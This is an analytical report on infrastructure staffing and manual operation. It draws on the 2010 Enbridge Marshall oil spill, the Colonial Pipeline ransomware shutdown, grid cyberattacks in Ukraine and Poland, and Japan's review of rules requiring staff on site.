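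To stop Line 6B, the controller turns off the pumps one station at a time in the direction of flow, from Griffith through La Porte, Niles and Mendon to Marshall. Stopping the downstream pumps first would leave the upstream ones pushing against slowing oil, which could raise the pressure too far. The controller also tightens a pressure-control valve further along to help keep the pipe full. The sequence takes a few minutes, and nobody has to be at the stations.

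Software helps detect leaks. Enbridge's leak-detection program compared the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, and could raise an alarm over periods of five minutes, 20 minutes and two hours. A large leak stands out from measurement errors within five minutes, but a small one may show up only over two hours. Enbridge also relied on aerial patrols and on calls from the public to its emergency line.

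### How many people a control room needs

Pipeline companies have merged control rooms, but none seems to have published how many rooms, stations and controllers it had before and after. The best available figures are for a single control room, Enbridge's, which grew from 89 controllers in January 2007 to 117 in July 2010 because the company had added pipelines. The room's support staff rose from 15 to 37 over the same period.

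With 22 controllers on duty, 117 employees is 5.3 per post, close to the five estimated earlier for any 24-hour post. At the same ratio, Enbridge would have had about 17 controllers on duty in early 2007, so it could take on the new pipelines by adding about five posts in Edmonton. Adding one post at each of the five pump stations from Griffith to Marshall would have needed just as many people and covered less than half of one pipeline.

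Merging control rooms saves few posts unless each controller takes on more work. Suppose a company has three rooms, each with two controllers and a shift lead on duty. Filling those nine posts takes about 45 employees. A single room with six controllers and one shift lead has seven posts and needs about 35. The merger cuts two shift-lead posts. To cut more, the company must have each controller watch more pipelines, which leaves less time to investigate a strange reading on any one of them.

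Some Enbridge controllers told investigators that the control room's staff had become less experienced during its rapid growth. The company chose shift leads more for their ability to manage people than for their technical knowledge, and did not regularly test whether those leads could still run a pipeline.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

On Sunday 25 July 2010, Enbridge planned to stop Line 6B for ten hours to suit its delivery schedule. At 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of the shutdown, more than six feet of the pipe split open in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, 0.6 miles downstream of the Marshall pump station. Cracks had grown from corrosion beneath the pipe's tape coating. Enbridge had assessed six crack-like defects there in 2005 and left them unrepaired.

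The pump station shut itself down, and pressure alarms appeared in Edmonton, about 1,500 miles away. Within five minutes the leak-detection program raised an alarm too. The controller was stopping the Marshall pumps anyway, so the alarms looked like side effects of the shutdown. He had 29 years' experience but was requalifying after six months' leave, working beside a mentor who had 30.

The analyst blamed column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms where oil doesn't fill the pipe. The leak alarm soon cleared by itself, which reassured the controllers. The alarm would have cleared after a rupture too, because it depends on flow and the flow had stopped.

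A bubble and a rupture can look alike from a control room. In both cases more oil goes in than comes out, and the pressure beyond the bubble or break stays low. But a bubble has a limited volume, so the pressure recovers once the pumps have filled it, which doesn't happen if the pipe has ruptured.

The night shift took over at about 8 p.m. Enbridge required a spoken handover but no written record, and neither the incoming controller nor one of the incoming shift leads heard about the leak alarm. The controller expected a difficult restart anyway, because the Niles station was out of service while an inspection device travelled through the line.

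An Enbridge controller started the pumps at 4:04 a.m., and a leak alarm appeared eight minutes later. The company's procedures told controllers to stop a pipeline if they couldn't clear a suspected bubble within ten minutes. When he reported that the pressure beyond Marshall was still almost zero, a shift lead and an analyst told him to keep pumping. Another controller found a draft procedure that allowed more time, and the other shift lead estimated that filling the bubble would take about 20 minutes.

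The controller had told the Sarnia terminal's operator that either the line had drained out or "I'm leaking," but he did not stop the line until 5:03. By then oil was entering the line at 396,000 gallons an hour, and the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart.

The amount of missing oil was plausible for a bubble. A mile of 30-inch pipe holds about 187,000 gallons. Even if he had pumped at the full rate for the whole hour, about 320,000 gallons would have been missing, which would fit in less than two miles of empty pipe. But the land around Marshall is fairly flat, and bubbles usually form where a pipeline changes height. The restart had also run longer than the shift lead had estimated, and the gap still hadn't filled.

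At 6:35 a shift lead telephoned the on-call supervisor. The analyst told them the leak alarm was false because the program was unreliable when the line contained a bubble. This reasoning was circular, since the staff had inferred the bubble from the alarms and the low pressure, then used it to dismiss the alarms. The supervisor told them to try again.

The second restart began at 7:20 and lasted 32 minutes. The Sarnia operator told investigators that he had warned both shift leads and the analyst of a possible leak, and that the analyst had dismissed his concern. The controller in Edmonton said that something "feels wrong" as he stopped the line. He had the authority to shut down a pipeline for any safety reason, so he could have refused the second restart. But he had three and a half years' experience, and he assumed that his shift leads knew at least as much as he did.

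| Time after the rupture | In Edmonton | Near Marshall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pressure alarms appear | The pipe splits and the pump station shuts down |
| 5 min | Leak alarm appears, then clears | Oil spreads through the wetland |
| 3 h | Line remains stopped | A gas utility sends a technician to check a smell |
| 3 h 27 min | Line remains stopped | A resident calls 911, and firefighters begin a search |
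| 10 h 6 min | First restart, for 59 minutes | More oil escapes |
| 13 h 22 min | Second restart, for 32 minutes | More oil escapes |
| 16 h 18 min | A shift lead asks about sending someone to look | Nobody goes |
| 17 h 19 min | Control room learns of the spill and closes valves | Another utility's worker reports oil in a creek |
| 17 h 43 min | Control room receives confirmation | An Enbridge employee has found the oil |

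The day shift's controller reviewed the data and noticed the large pressure drop from the evening before. At 10:16 a.m. a shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send somebody to walk the line. The manager thought not. He suspected the computer or the instruments, and argued that people would have smelled a rupture and phoned. He also agreed to a third restart. Before it began, a worker for Consumers Energy, a local gas and electricity company, called Enbridge's emergency line.

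During the two restarts, operators had pumped about 683,000 gallons of oil into the broken pipe, 81 percent of the 843,000 gallons that escaped. Oil reached the Kalamazoo River, and about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to it. By 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

Enbridge had adopted the ten-minute limit because its Edmonton controllers made a similar mistake in March 1991, when Line 3 ruptured in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons, twice as much as at Marshall. The Tyee (2012), a Canadian news site, reported that the controllers in 1991 also kept pumping for more than an hour. The written limit didn't help in 2010, because the staff treated it as negotiable once they had settled on an explanation.

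Enbridge's Canadian regulator, the National Energy Board, also found that the staff had repeatedly misread alarms and departed from approved procedures. PHMSA proposed a then-record fine of $3.7 million, according to *NTSB*, an Oil & Gas Journal article on the investigators' findings.

### The crew half an hour away

Enbridge had a maintenance shop in Marshall. One of its employees confirmed the spill 24 minutes after the call from Consumers Energy, and four were at the scene within half an hour. The drive was short, but for more than 16 hours nobody in the control room seems to have asked about sending anyone to look. The first leak alarm met Enbridge's definition of a severe alarm, which required the controller to inform staff on site or on call.

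An employee who went out soon after that alarm would have had about three hours of daylight. Finding the oil before 4 a.m. would have prevented the restarts, which caused about four-fifths of the spill. As at Mission Substation in 2003, the company had somebody nearby but didn't send them.

By contrast, sending someone at 10:16 a.m., when the shift lead finally asked, would have gained little beyond ruling out the third restart. The pumps had already stopped, and the utility worker called an hour later.

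People near Marshall had noticed the smell within about three hours. Firefighters checked industrial buildings and pipeline facilities with a gas detector that probably couldn't register crude oil except at very close range, and left at 10:54 p.m. without finding the source. 911 received seven more calls about the smell before the leak was discovered, and the dispatcher kept telling callers that firefighters had already investigated. Meanwhile, the manager in Chicago took the lack of calls to Enbridge as a sign that nothing had leaked.

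Enbridge mailed safety leaflets to 509 addresses in Marshall in May 2010, and three local firefighters had attended its training that February. But in a 2009 survey of people living near pipelines, 45 percent couldn't recall receiving any pipeline information in the previous two years. The NTSB counted poor public awareness among the causes of the prolonged release.

A resident operator at the pump station would probably have connected the station's trip and the zero pressure at its outlet with the smell of oil nearby. Firefighters smelled the oil and controllers knew about the alarms, but neither group knew what the other had noticed. However, a short visit by someone from the maintenance shop would have achieved the same as a resident operator.

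A local override would have been a poor remedy, because closing a valve against running pumps can raise the pressure enough to burst the pipe somewhere else. An operator at Marshall would first have had to phone to get the upstream pumps stopped.

Once Enbridge's controllers accepted that the pipeline had broken, they remotely closed valves on both sides of the rupture within about a minute, sealing off a section just under three miles long. Less than seven weeks later, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas, partly because workers had to drive to valves and close them by hand.

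Since 2022 PHMSA has required most large new pipelines to have valves that the company can close within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. At Marshall, the 30 minutes would have started only in the 18th hour, when someone identified the rupture.

Containing the oil still took people on the ground. The first four Enbridge workers on the scene put barriers across a creek downstream, but some of the barriers were unsuitable for fast-flowing water, and the workers did little near the rupture. The spill contractors named in the company's emergency plan were more than ten hours away.

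### A yearly test of a communication plan

PHMSA's 2009 control-room rule was still new when the Marshall pipeline broke, and companies had until February 2012 to put their new procedures into practice.

49 CFR 195.446(c)(3) requires oil and fuel pipeline companies to test and verify an internal communication plan that provides adequate means to operate a pipeline manually and safely when they can't use SCADA. They must do this at least once each calendar year, with no more than 15 months between tests. The next clause sets the same schedule for testing any backup SCADA system.

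The emphasis on communication makes sense because no single person can run a long pipeline by hand. Workers first have to reach the pump stations and delivery terminals. A worker at the receiving end opens the valves into a tank and confirms it by telephone or radio. Workers at the pump stations then start their pumps in an agreed order and report the pressures to a coordinator, who checks whether any are too high or too low. If the pipeline carries several fuels one after another, someone must also track where each begins, so that diesel doesn't end up in a jet-fuel tank.

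The workers also need a substitute for the leak alarms, such as recording how much enters and leaves the pipeline and comparing the totals every hour or so. This is slower than software, and a broken pipeline can lose a lot in an hour, as Marshall shows.

A grid crew that loses remote control can restore one substation at a time, but a pump station can do little unless its neighbours and the terminal are ready too, so running a pipeline manually takes a lot of people. A pipeline with 60 pump stations that needed one qualified person at each, day and night, would need 240 people, not counting terminal staff. This assumes four people cover each post in 12-hour shifts, as in the waterworks example.

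The clause doesn't set a minimum number of trained people or a time limit for their arrival, whereas Nebraska sets a one-hour limit for remotely operated wastewater plants. It also doesn't require a company to move any oil by hand during the test, so a company could plausibly meet it with telephone calls alone.

### Colonial stops its pipeline

Colonial Pipeline's system runs from Texas to New Jersey. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators on 8 June 2021 that it has more than 5,500 miles (about 8,900 km) of pipeline and carries over 100 million gallons of gasoline, diesel, jet fuel and other products a day, nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast (hearing transcript, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

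Early on Friday 7 May 2021, staff discovered that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted some of the company's business computers and wanted a ransom. Blount believed the group had got in through an old remote-access account, which nobody was supposed to be using and which required only a password.

The business computers were connected to the network that controlled the pipeline, so an operations supervisor ordered a shutdown in case the malicious software had spread to the control network or was about to. Investigators later found no sign that it had spread. Colonial's staff still controlled their pumps but chose to stop them because they no longer trusted the computers, whereas at Bremanger and Oldsmar the worry was a command that nobody at the company had meant to send.

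Blount decided that evening to negotiate, and the company paid about $4.4 million the next day. The pipeline restarted on the afternoon of Wednesday 12 May. At 100 million gallons a day, a complete stop of that length would have held back more than 500 million gallons. Many filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

Colonial ran some segments manually during the shutdown. But its executives decided that paying the ransom and restarting with computerised controls would be faster than relying on manual operation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. Blount testified that the decryption tool the company got for the ransom worked but was imperfect, and a month later the company was only just restoring seven of its finance systems.

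Colonial still had some people who could run segments manually, but this is weak evidence about whether the whole line could have run that way. It isn't clear how much fuel moved through the manual segments, and running only a few avoids much of the coordination problem, particularly if each has its own supply and storage.

### Two readings of the rule

PHMSA inspected Colonial's control-room records in 2020, before the attack. On 5 May 2022 it proposed penalties of $986,400 for several alleged violations. The largest part, $846,300, was for failing to test the plan for manual operation at six locations between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey.

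Colonial argued that its use of manual operation during real events elsewhere on its system counted as testing. The rule's wording partly supports this, since it refers to a communication plan for "the pipeline" and doesn't mention individual control rooms. A real failure can also be a harder test than a drill, because operators can't schedule it for a convenient time.

PHMSA wanted a test for every control room, which seems the better reading if the purpose is to find out whether the plan would work. Each room has its own staff, telephone lines and stations to reach, so a successful manual operation at one won't show whether another's contact list is outdated. A real event could still be a fair test of the room that handled it if the company recorded what happened and corrected any problems.

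*PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, argues that the rule requires only a communication plan, and that nobody has shown it is practicable to run such a complex pipeline by hand. The firm also warned that the penalty could discourage companies from shutting down during an attack, even when an intruder might be able to take over the controls. Vinson & Elkins advises energy companies, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of the rule.

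Its point about the wording is strong, because a requirement to test a plan for manual operation does not oblige an operator to keep fuel flowing manually. Its warning about shutdowns is less convincing. The alleged violation was the lack of tests, not the decision to stop, and Colonial could have tested its plan every year and still shut down on 7 May.

PHMSA had encouraged the confusion by linking the case to the cyberattack. In its 2022 notice, it said that Colonial's improvised approach to a manual restart had risked further delay and worsened the fuel shortage. When the two sides settled in 2023, PHMSA accepted that the attack was unrelated to the violation. Colonial agreed to pay $948,400, only $38,000 less than PHMSA had originally proposed.

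The small reduction suggests that PHMSA gave up little of its case about the missed tests. But the settlement removes most of the support for the popular claim that Colonial paid a fine because its lack of preparation prolonged the shutdown. It also doesn't show that better preparation would have made no difference, since a settlement is a negotiated agreement, not a finding about how fast the pipeline could have restarted.

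### Who could still run the line by hand

News reports of Blount's Senate testimony disagree about how many workers Colonial still had who could run the system manually. Oil & Gas Journal reported him as saying that many of the older workers with that skill had been retiring. BIC Magazine, a trade publication, said that those workers were mostly retired or dead.

The milder version is more likely to be right about the company's position, because it comes from a fuller account of the hearing and fits better with Colonial having run some segments by hand. Either way, the chief executive acknowledged that the company was losing these skills as people left, and said it would look at its ability to operate manually.

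This shortage differs in kind from the one POWERGRID described in India. Colonial had about 950 employees, according to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), his prepared statement to a House committee the next day. Even with a full workforce, it could have lacked people who had run a station without SCADA, because newer employees rarely need to. Hiring more controllers wouldn't solve that unless somebody taught them the manual work while the older employees were still there.

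Following either reading of the federal rule might not reveal the problem. Staff at all six locations could pass a test of the communication plan by reaching the right people by telephone, even if few of those people had ever run a pump station by hand. A company could check whether its current employees can do so by having them run one segment from the stations without SCADA for a full shift once a year.

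## Grid attacks in Ukraine and Poland that disabled remote control

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at dozens of substations run by three Ukrainian electricity companies, then wrecked the equipment that the control rooms would have used to close them again. About 225,000 customers lost power. Crews restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and operating the breakers by hand.

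Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, intruders disabled remote control at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, but no customer lost power. The same morning, they stopped the turbine at a staffed Polish heating plant. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attributes the Ukrainian attack to the Russian state. Britain and the European Union blame Russia's Federal Security Service for the attack on Poland's grid, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

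### Dozens of substations in one afternoon

The three Ukrainian companies, Kyivoblenergo, Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo, each distribute electricity in one region. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how, at about 3:30 p.m., operators watched intruders move the cursors on their screens and shut down substations. The intruders had changed the passwords, so the operators couldn't log back in. The operators saw the commands but had lost control of their screens, so they couldn't reverse them there as an operator at Oldsmar's waterworks could.

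The intruders then made the damage harder to undo. They overwrote the built-in software of the small converters that passed the control room's commands to substation equipment, permanently disabling them. Even with clean computers, operators could no longer have closed a breaker from the control room. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, compares this to blowing up bridges. The intruders also wiped many of the companies' computers, and at 6 p.m. they cut the backup power to a control centre.

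The attackers targeted the telephones too, which a control room needs to direct crews once SCADA is gone. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes a flood of false calls that disabled one company's call centre for three hours. The intruders also scheduled a shutdown of a telephone exchange's backup power, and the laboratory thinks the two actions together seriously hampered communication among responders. E-ISAC thought the false calls were meant mainly to frustrate customers. Both could be right, because a call centre and an internal exchange serve different people.

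Published counts of the affected substations range from 27 to over 50. Kyivoblenergo told its customers that it had lost 30, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, published in January 2016 by SANS, a cybersecurity training firm. E-ISAC repeats those numbers but gives a total of at least 27 for all three companies. It adds that the real total is probably higher, which it must be, since Kyivoblenergo alone lost 30. Idaho National Laboratory later put the total at over 50, which is consistent with Kyivoblenergo's count if the other two companies lost more than 20 between them.

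Even a count of 50 substations could be too low. Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations supplied about 80,000 of the customers who lost power, or roughly 2,700 per substation. At that ratio, the other 145,000 customers would have depended on about 54 more, for a total of 84. But city substations usually serve more people than rural ones, and Prykarpattyaoblenergo's region includes the city of Ivano-Frankivsk, so a total not far above 50 is plausible.

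### Restoring power from trucks

Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and reclosed the breakers by hand, according to SANS. Kyivoblenergo had restored all its customers by 6:56 p.m., nearly three and a half hours after the intrusion began. The three companies took three to six hours to restore power.

Nobody seems to have published how many of these substations had an operator on site. E&E News reported that Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". Her remark suggests that many of the sites were unstaffed, or at least had nobody there who could switch the breakers.

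Manual mode let the crews close the breakers and, if it worked like the selector switch described earlier, probably also kept the intruders from opening them again. That protection mattered because the companies' SCADA systems were still infected while the crews worked.

Restoring a substation by hand takes time. A crew normally checks the protection relays first, to see whether a breaker opened because of a real fault, and makes sure nobody is working on the line. Then it closes the breaker that brings power in, followed by those for the outgoing lines, usually one at a time. Closing them all together could overload the transformer, because heaters and refrigerators that have been off for hours all start at once. The crew reports each step by telephone or radio to a dispatcher, who has to track the network on paper or a whiteboard. SANS warned that running a network without automated dispatch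 carries its own risks.

The number of crews mattered as much as the distance they had to drive. Kyivoblenergo said the intrusion ended at about 4:30 p.m., which left under two and a half hours to finish restoring 30 substations. If work began only then and each substation took a crew one hour, including the drive, the company needed at least 12 crews working at once. The one-hour figure is a guess, but even at half an hour per substation, the company would have needed at least six.

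A smaller attack in Kyiv a year later ended sooner. On 17 December 2016, RTUs at the Pivnichna substation went offline at 11:53 p.m. and part of the city lost power, according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017). Power returned 72 minutes later, at 1:05 a.m. With the RTUs offline, somebody presumably closed the breakers at the substation, which was the only site to visit.

An attack on many substations at once would therefore strain a company that has sized its crews for ordinary faults. POWERGRID's 84 maintenance hubs serve about 3.5 substations each. If all of a hub's substations needed a visit on the same day, and each drive took the one and a half to two hours estimated earlier, a single crew would drive six to eight hours to reach the fourth. Splitting the staff into several crews would help only if each crew had someone qualified to do the switching.

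The Ukrainian crews also had good weather. Sobczak and Behr write that temperatures reached the 50s Fahrenheit (above 10°C) in much of the country, although December there is normally freezing. In snow, crews would have driven more slowly, and customers would have had more reason to worry about losing their heating.

Restoring remote control took far longer than restoring power. More than two months later, according to Idaho National Laboratory, the companies were still operating the substations manually because they couldn't control the breakers remotely. CISA's alert also described them as still running under constraints after power had returned. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take about 250 employees. The companies may instead have sent crews only when a breaker needed switching. That would take far fewer people, but a crew would have to drive to the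 substation for even a routine change to the network.

### How far newer equipment keeps manual control

The crews needed equipment they could operate at the substation. Behr and Sobczak (2016), in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*, attribute the quick recovery to Soviet-era manual controls that were still in place. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

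Most breakers in newer substations still have a mechanical lever or button, and often a handle for winding the spring that drives the contacts, because maintenance crews need them. But anyone using these controls has to stand next to the breaker as it closes, which is dangerous if the line still has a fault. Many companies therefore prefer their staff to switch from a panel some distance away.

The panel has changed more. In an older substation, turning a switch on the panel sends current from the station battery through copper wires to the breaker's coil. No software is involved, so an intruder on the network can't disable the switch. In many newer substations, the crew presses a button on a digital relay or touches a symbol on a local screen, and software passes the command to the breaker. The crew can still operate the breaker on site, but only while those devices work.

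In the Polish attack, intruders wiped local control screens at some of the wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer security incident team. In two cases they deleted essential files from devices that combine protection and control. Those devices shut down and couldn't restart. A crew arriving at such a substation might have found nothing working on the panel and had to use the breaker's own mechanism. It would also have had to consider whether switching was safe without the device's protection.

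A substation can have both modern equipment and a manual fallback if its designers keep a hard-wired switch that bypasses the software. No country seems to publish how many of its substations have one. The virtual relays that Idaho National Laboratory describes would make keeping the switch more important, because several relays could fail at once if the computer running them failed.

After the Ukrainian attack, American experts disagreed about how much to spend on such fallbacks. E&E News described a 2015 paper by Michael Assante of SANS and two colleagues, who wanted more people and more non-programmable controls at the most vital parts of the grid. They recalled "Fred", an operator from a generation earlier who slept at the substation with his dog and changed settings when told to. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security firm Tenable, called it a step backward to pursue manual operation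 at the expense of digital defences. His objection has some force, since a utility's security budget is limited and better digital security might stop an attack altogether. But manual controls are useful only after those defences have failed, so they address a different stage of the attack.

Marty Edwards, who then led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with people to send out in one small region than for one spread across several states. A company with a wide service area can still restore power manually, but it needs enough trained people in each part of that area, as well as manual switches.

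A bill in Congress would have provided $11.5 million to study how well analogue and other non-digital controls withstand remote attacks. Congress passed a version of it in late 2019. The law supported research but didn't require utilities to keep manual controls.

### Polish farms that kept generating

The attack on Poland's wind and solar farms came during cold weather and snowstorms. Each farm sends its electricity to a grid connection point, a substation that raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts and feeds the local distribution network. The intruders corrupted the software on some of the RTUs in these substations so that they restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on others. The company that runs the local network lost contact with at least 30 farms and could no longer control them remotely.

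The farms kept producing electricity. A wind turbine's own controller turns its blades to suit the wind, and a solar farm's inverters convert current whenever the sun shines, so neither needs constant instructions from a control room. A closed breaker also stays closed until something trips it. SANS had made this argument about Ukraine, where some early commentators thought that wiping computers had caused the blackout. Losing SCADA leaves a power system in its existing state, so somebody has to open a breaker to cut the supply. The intruders in Ukraine did that before disabling remote control, and those in Poland don't seem to have done it.

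CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation, but says that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The farms' owners would have borne most of the direct cost, because they would have sold less electricity until a crew arrived.

Losing remote control still matters on days when strong wind and low demand overload a line, because the network company may need a wind farm to cut its output. Without the RTU, the company would have to telephone the farm's owner or disconnect the farm from the company's end of the line. The destruction of the two protection devices was potentially more serious, because a short circuit might have lasted until a more distant relay cleared it.

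CERT Polska describes such connection substations as typically unstaffed and remotely managed. It doesn't give the reason, but cost is a clear one. A 10-megawatt solar farm in Poland produces roughly 10,000 megawatt-hours a year. Staffing a post there 24 hours a day would add about $53 to the cost of each megawatt-hour at the American wage used earlier, or about $18 at a third of that wage. For much of that time, the farm would be dark and producing nothing. Posts at all 30 sites would take about 150 employees, who would have very little to do on a normal day.

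These substations were built without staff, so nobody had to leave. Building more of them can still reduce the number of sites with an operator. A 200-megawatt coal-fired unit running at half its capacity produces about as much electricity as 11 wind farms of 30 megawatts each, if those average 30 percent of capacity. Replacing the coal unit with the farms could remove one staffed site and add 11 unstaffed ones. This also has security advantages, because no single farm matters much to the grid. But the farms often use the same equipment, so one method of attack can work at many of them. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, by Dragos, a security firm that worked on the response, calls the attack in Poland the first major coordinated attack on small, scattered energy sites at scale.

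### Repairing 30 sites

Neither the farms' owners nor the investigators seem to have published how long the repair visits took. Phil Tonkin, a chief technology officer at Dragos, told SecurityWeek that there was now a process for repairing the RTUs, but some were too badly damaged to restore in the field. Crews at those sites would have needed replacements, and perhaps a second visit if they hadn't brought any.

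The intruders also slowed repairs by resetting the devices that linked the older equipment to the network, changing their passwords, and giving them unreachable addresses. CERT Polska thinks they did this to delay recovery. An engineer might normally correct such settings from an office in a few minutes, but here someone probably had to go to the substation and connect a laptop.

If a crew could repair one farm a day, five crews would need roughly six working days to repair 30 farms. Snow or missing parts would delay them further. Spares could easily run short, because most of the affected farms used the same model of RTU and an owner would normally expect to replace one at a time. After the Ukrainian attack, E-ISAC had advised companies to consider how many spare devices they would need to regain control.

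The farms were still generating, so their owners could wait a few days, but the Ukrainian companies had to send somebody immediately because their customers had no power.

### The heating plant with operators

The smaller of two Polish heating plants attacked that day had people who could respond quickly. It is a combined heat and power plant, which burns fuel to generate electricity and supply heat, and it serves about 50,000 residents with heat. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, based on more than three months of investigation, reconstructs the morning.

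The intruder became active in the plant's network at about 5:30 a.m. At about 7:00, the intruder attacked the plant's industrial controllers, small computers that run particular machines, by switching them to "stop" and setting a password to prevent anyone from restarting them. The steam turbine and the equipment that treats water for the plant's own use shut down. The plant could no longer produce heat and electricity together.

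Staff began to restore the plant at about 7:30. They returned the controllers to their factory settings, which removed the password, and loaded backup copies of the control programs. CERT Polska credits their quick response with keeping the outage short, though it doesn't say exactly how long the turbine was down. No customer lost heat or electricity.

The staff recovered the plant without knowing that it had been attacked. Contractors were doing maintenance there, and management first assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. Management reported the event to CERT Polska only for information. The investigators suspected an attack because they already knew of others that day. The intruder remained in the network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the repairs had started.

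The Polish staff's wrong explanation did little harm to the recovery, since resetting a controller and reloading its program was also a sensible response to a contractor's mistake. At Lowermoor, by contrast, staff who blamed the lime equipment left the real problem alone for more than a day. But the Polish staff had no reason to look for an intruder or disconnect the network, so they may have been lucky that nobody stopped the controllers again. The resets also erased records that investigators later wanted.

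| | Ukrainian substations, 2015 | Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Over 50 | At least 30 | 1 |
| Operators on site | Apparently few | Typically none | Almost certainly |
| What the intruders did | Opened breakers, then disabled remote control | Disabled remote control | Stopped controllers and locked them |
| Immediate effect | About 225,000 customers lost power | Generation continued | Turbine and water treatment stopped |
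| First recovery work | Within a few hours | Not published | After about 30 minutes |
| Supply to customers restored | In 3 to 6 hours | Never lost | Never lost |
| Remote control restored | After more than two months | Not published | Not published |

### Whether the staff made the difference

Comparing the staffed heating plant with the unstaffed farms gives only weak evidence about staffing, because the intruders stopped the controllers at the plant but destroyed the link to the network company at the farms. The plant's half-hour response looks much better than a journey of several hours. However, the plant's turbine stopped while the farms kept generating, so the unstaffed sites would look safer if we counted only what happened to the machines.

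The sites also differ in design. A plant with boilers, steam and a turbine is harder to restart than a solar farm and needs closer attention, which is why it has operators. District heating may also have protected customers, because the hot water already in the pipes and radiators usually keeps buildings warm for some time. CERT Polska's praise for the operators is good evidence that they shortened the outage, but it doesn't show that customers would have lost heat without them.

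It isn't certain that the people who started the recovery were in the building at 7:00. Plants like this normally have operators on every shift, and the contractors' work makes it more likely that somebody was there. But an engineer living nearby could also have arrived within half an hour. For such a plant, a person on call at that distance might have done almost as well as someone on site, if somebody noticed the stopped turbine immediately.

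The attack on the larger heating plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, is a further reason for caution. The intruders tried to destroy the data on its computers, but security software detected and blocked the attempt. The plant's control-room operators played no part, as far as CERT Polska's account shows. Having people on site didn't protect this plant, though they would have been valuable if the software had failed.

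The attack on the smaller plant makes a stronger case for on-site staff. Its controllers had to be reset and their programs reloaded, and without staff there, customers could have waited longer for heat in a snowstorm. The farms' damaged devices also needed on-site repairs, but nobody depended on those repairs for heat. The value of a fast response therefore depends heavily on what stops working and how long customers can do without it.

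The Ukrainian companies could provide a fairer test than the Polish sites. Intruders opened the same kind of equipment in the same way on the same afternoon, and some of the substations may have had operators while others didn't. The companies' switching logs should record when each breaker closed again. Comparing those times at staffed and unstaffed substations of similar size, and noting how far each crew had to drive, would give a direct estimate of the time an on-site operator saved.

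## Laws that require a person on site: Japan and nuclear reactors

Owners of substations, dams and pipelines have mostly been free to decide whether to keep an operator on site, but some laws require a person to be there. Since 2021 Japan has revised or reinterpreted about a thousand provisions that required a person to stay in one place or do only one job, partly because officials expect a shortage of workers. In the United States, nuclear power plants must have a licensed crew on site, but since April 2026 developers of new reactors have been able to apply under a more flexible rule.

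### Japan's 1,371 provisions

In November 2021 Japan set up a commission, chaired by the prime minister, that later reviewed "analog" regulations. These rules assume someone will do a task in person or on paper, such as inspecting equipment by eye or posting a notice on a wall. The Digital Agency's *アナログ規制の見直しに係る取組の概要について* (2024), an overview of the review, puts stationing and exclusive-duty rules in one category. Stationing rules require someone to stay at a workplace or site, and exclusive-duty rules forbid that person to hold a second post, for example by requiring a separate engineer for each construction site.

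The government found 1,371 provisions of this kind and decided that 351 needed no change. Ministries had dealt with the other 1,020 by 30 September 2025, according to a later progress report by the Digital Agency, *アナログ規制見直しに関する取組の進捗状況等について* (2025).

These figures count provisions, so they don't show how many people left a site. A ministry could also complete a revision just by issuing a notice that an existing rule already allowed remote work. The agency's four examples of changed stationing and exclusive-duty rules all come from care and welfare. Managers of home-care offices may now telework if it doesn't disrupt management, and an infection-control officer at a nursing home may do the same job at another home.

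Since December 2024, one engineer in Japan has been able to cover two construction sites that previously needed an engineer each, according to *現場技術者の専任合理化* (2024), a summary from the infrastructure ministry (MLIT). The contracts must be below a set value, and the sites must be no more than about two hours apart. The company must also install equipment for viewing the sites remotely and appoint a contact person.

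Officials cited labour shortages as a reason for the review, but listed them after slow economic growth and Japan's delay in adopting digital technology. The review's founding plan, デジタル臨時行政調査会's *デジタル原則に照らした規制の一括見直しプラン* (2022), gives the reasons in that order and expects the shortages to come as the population ages. The digital minister, Karen Makishima, used the same order in a presentation that March (牧島 (2022), in *デジタル原則を踏まえた規制の横断的な見直しの進捗と課題について*). She cited a forecast that the population would fall from 126 million in 2019 to 102 million in 2050. Both documents describe a future shortage, and neither reports how many of the posts required by the rules were empty.

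### Watching a thermal power station from elsewhere

Japan had relaxed one important on-site staffing rule before the review began. Until 2021, technicians had to monitor and control large thermal power stations constantly from on site. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) proposed the change in *火力発電所における常時監視制御の遠隔化に向けた検討について* (2020), on the grounds that better technology had made off-site control possible. Hydropower, geothermal and other renewable plants could already run without constant monitoring under certain conditions.

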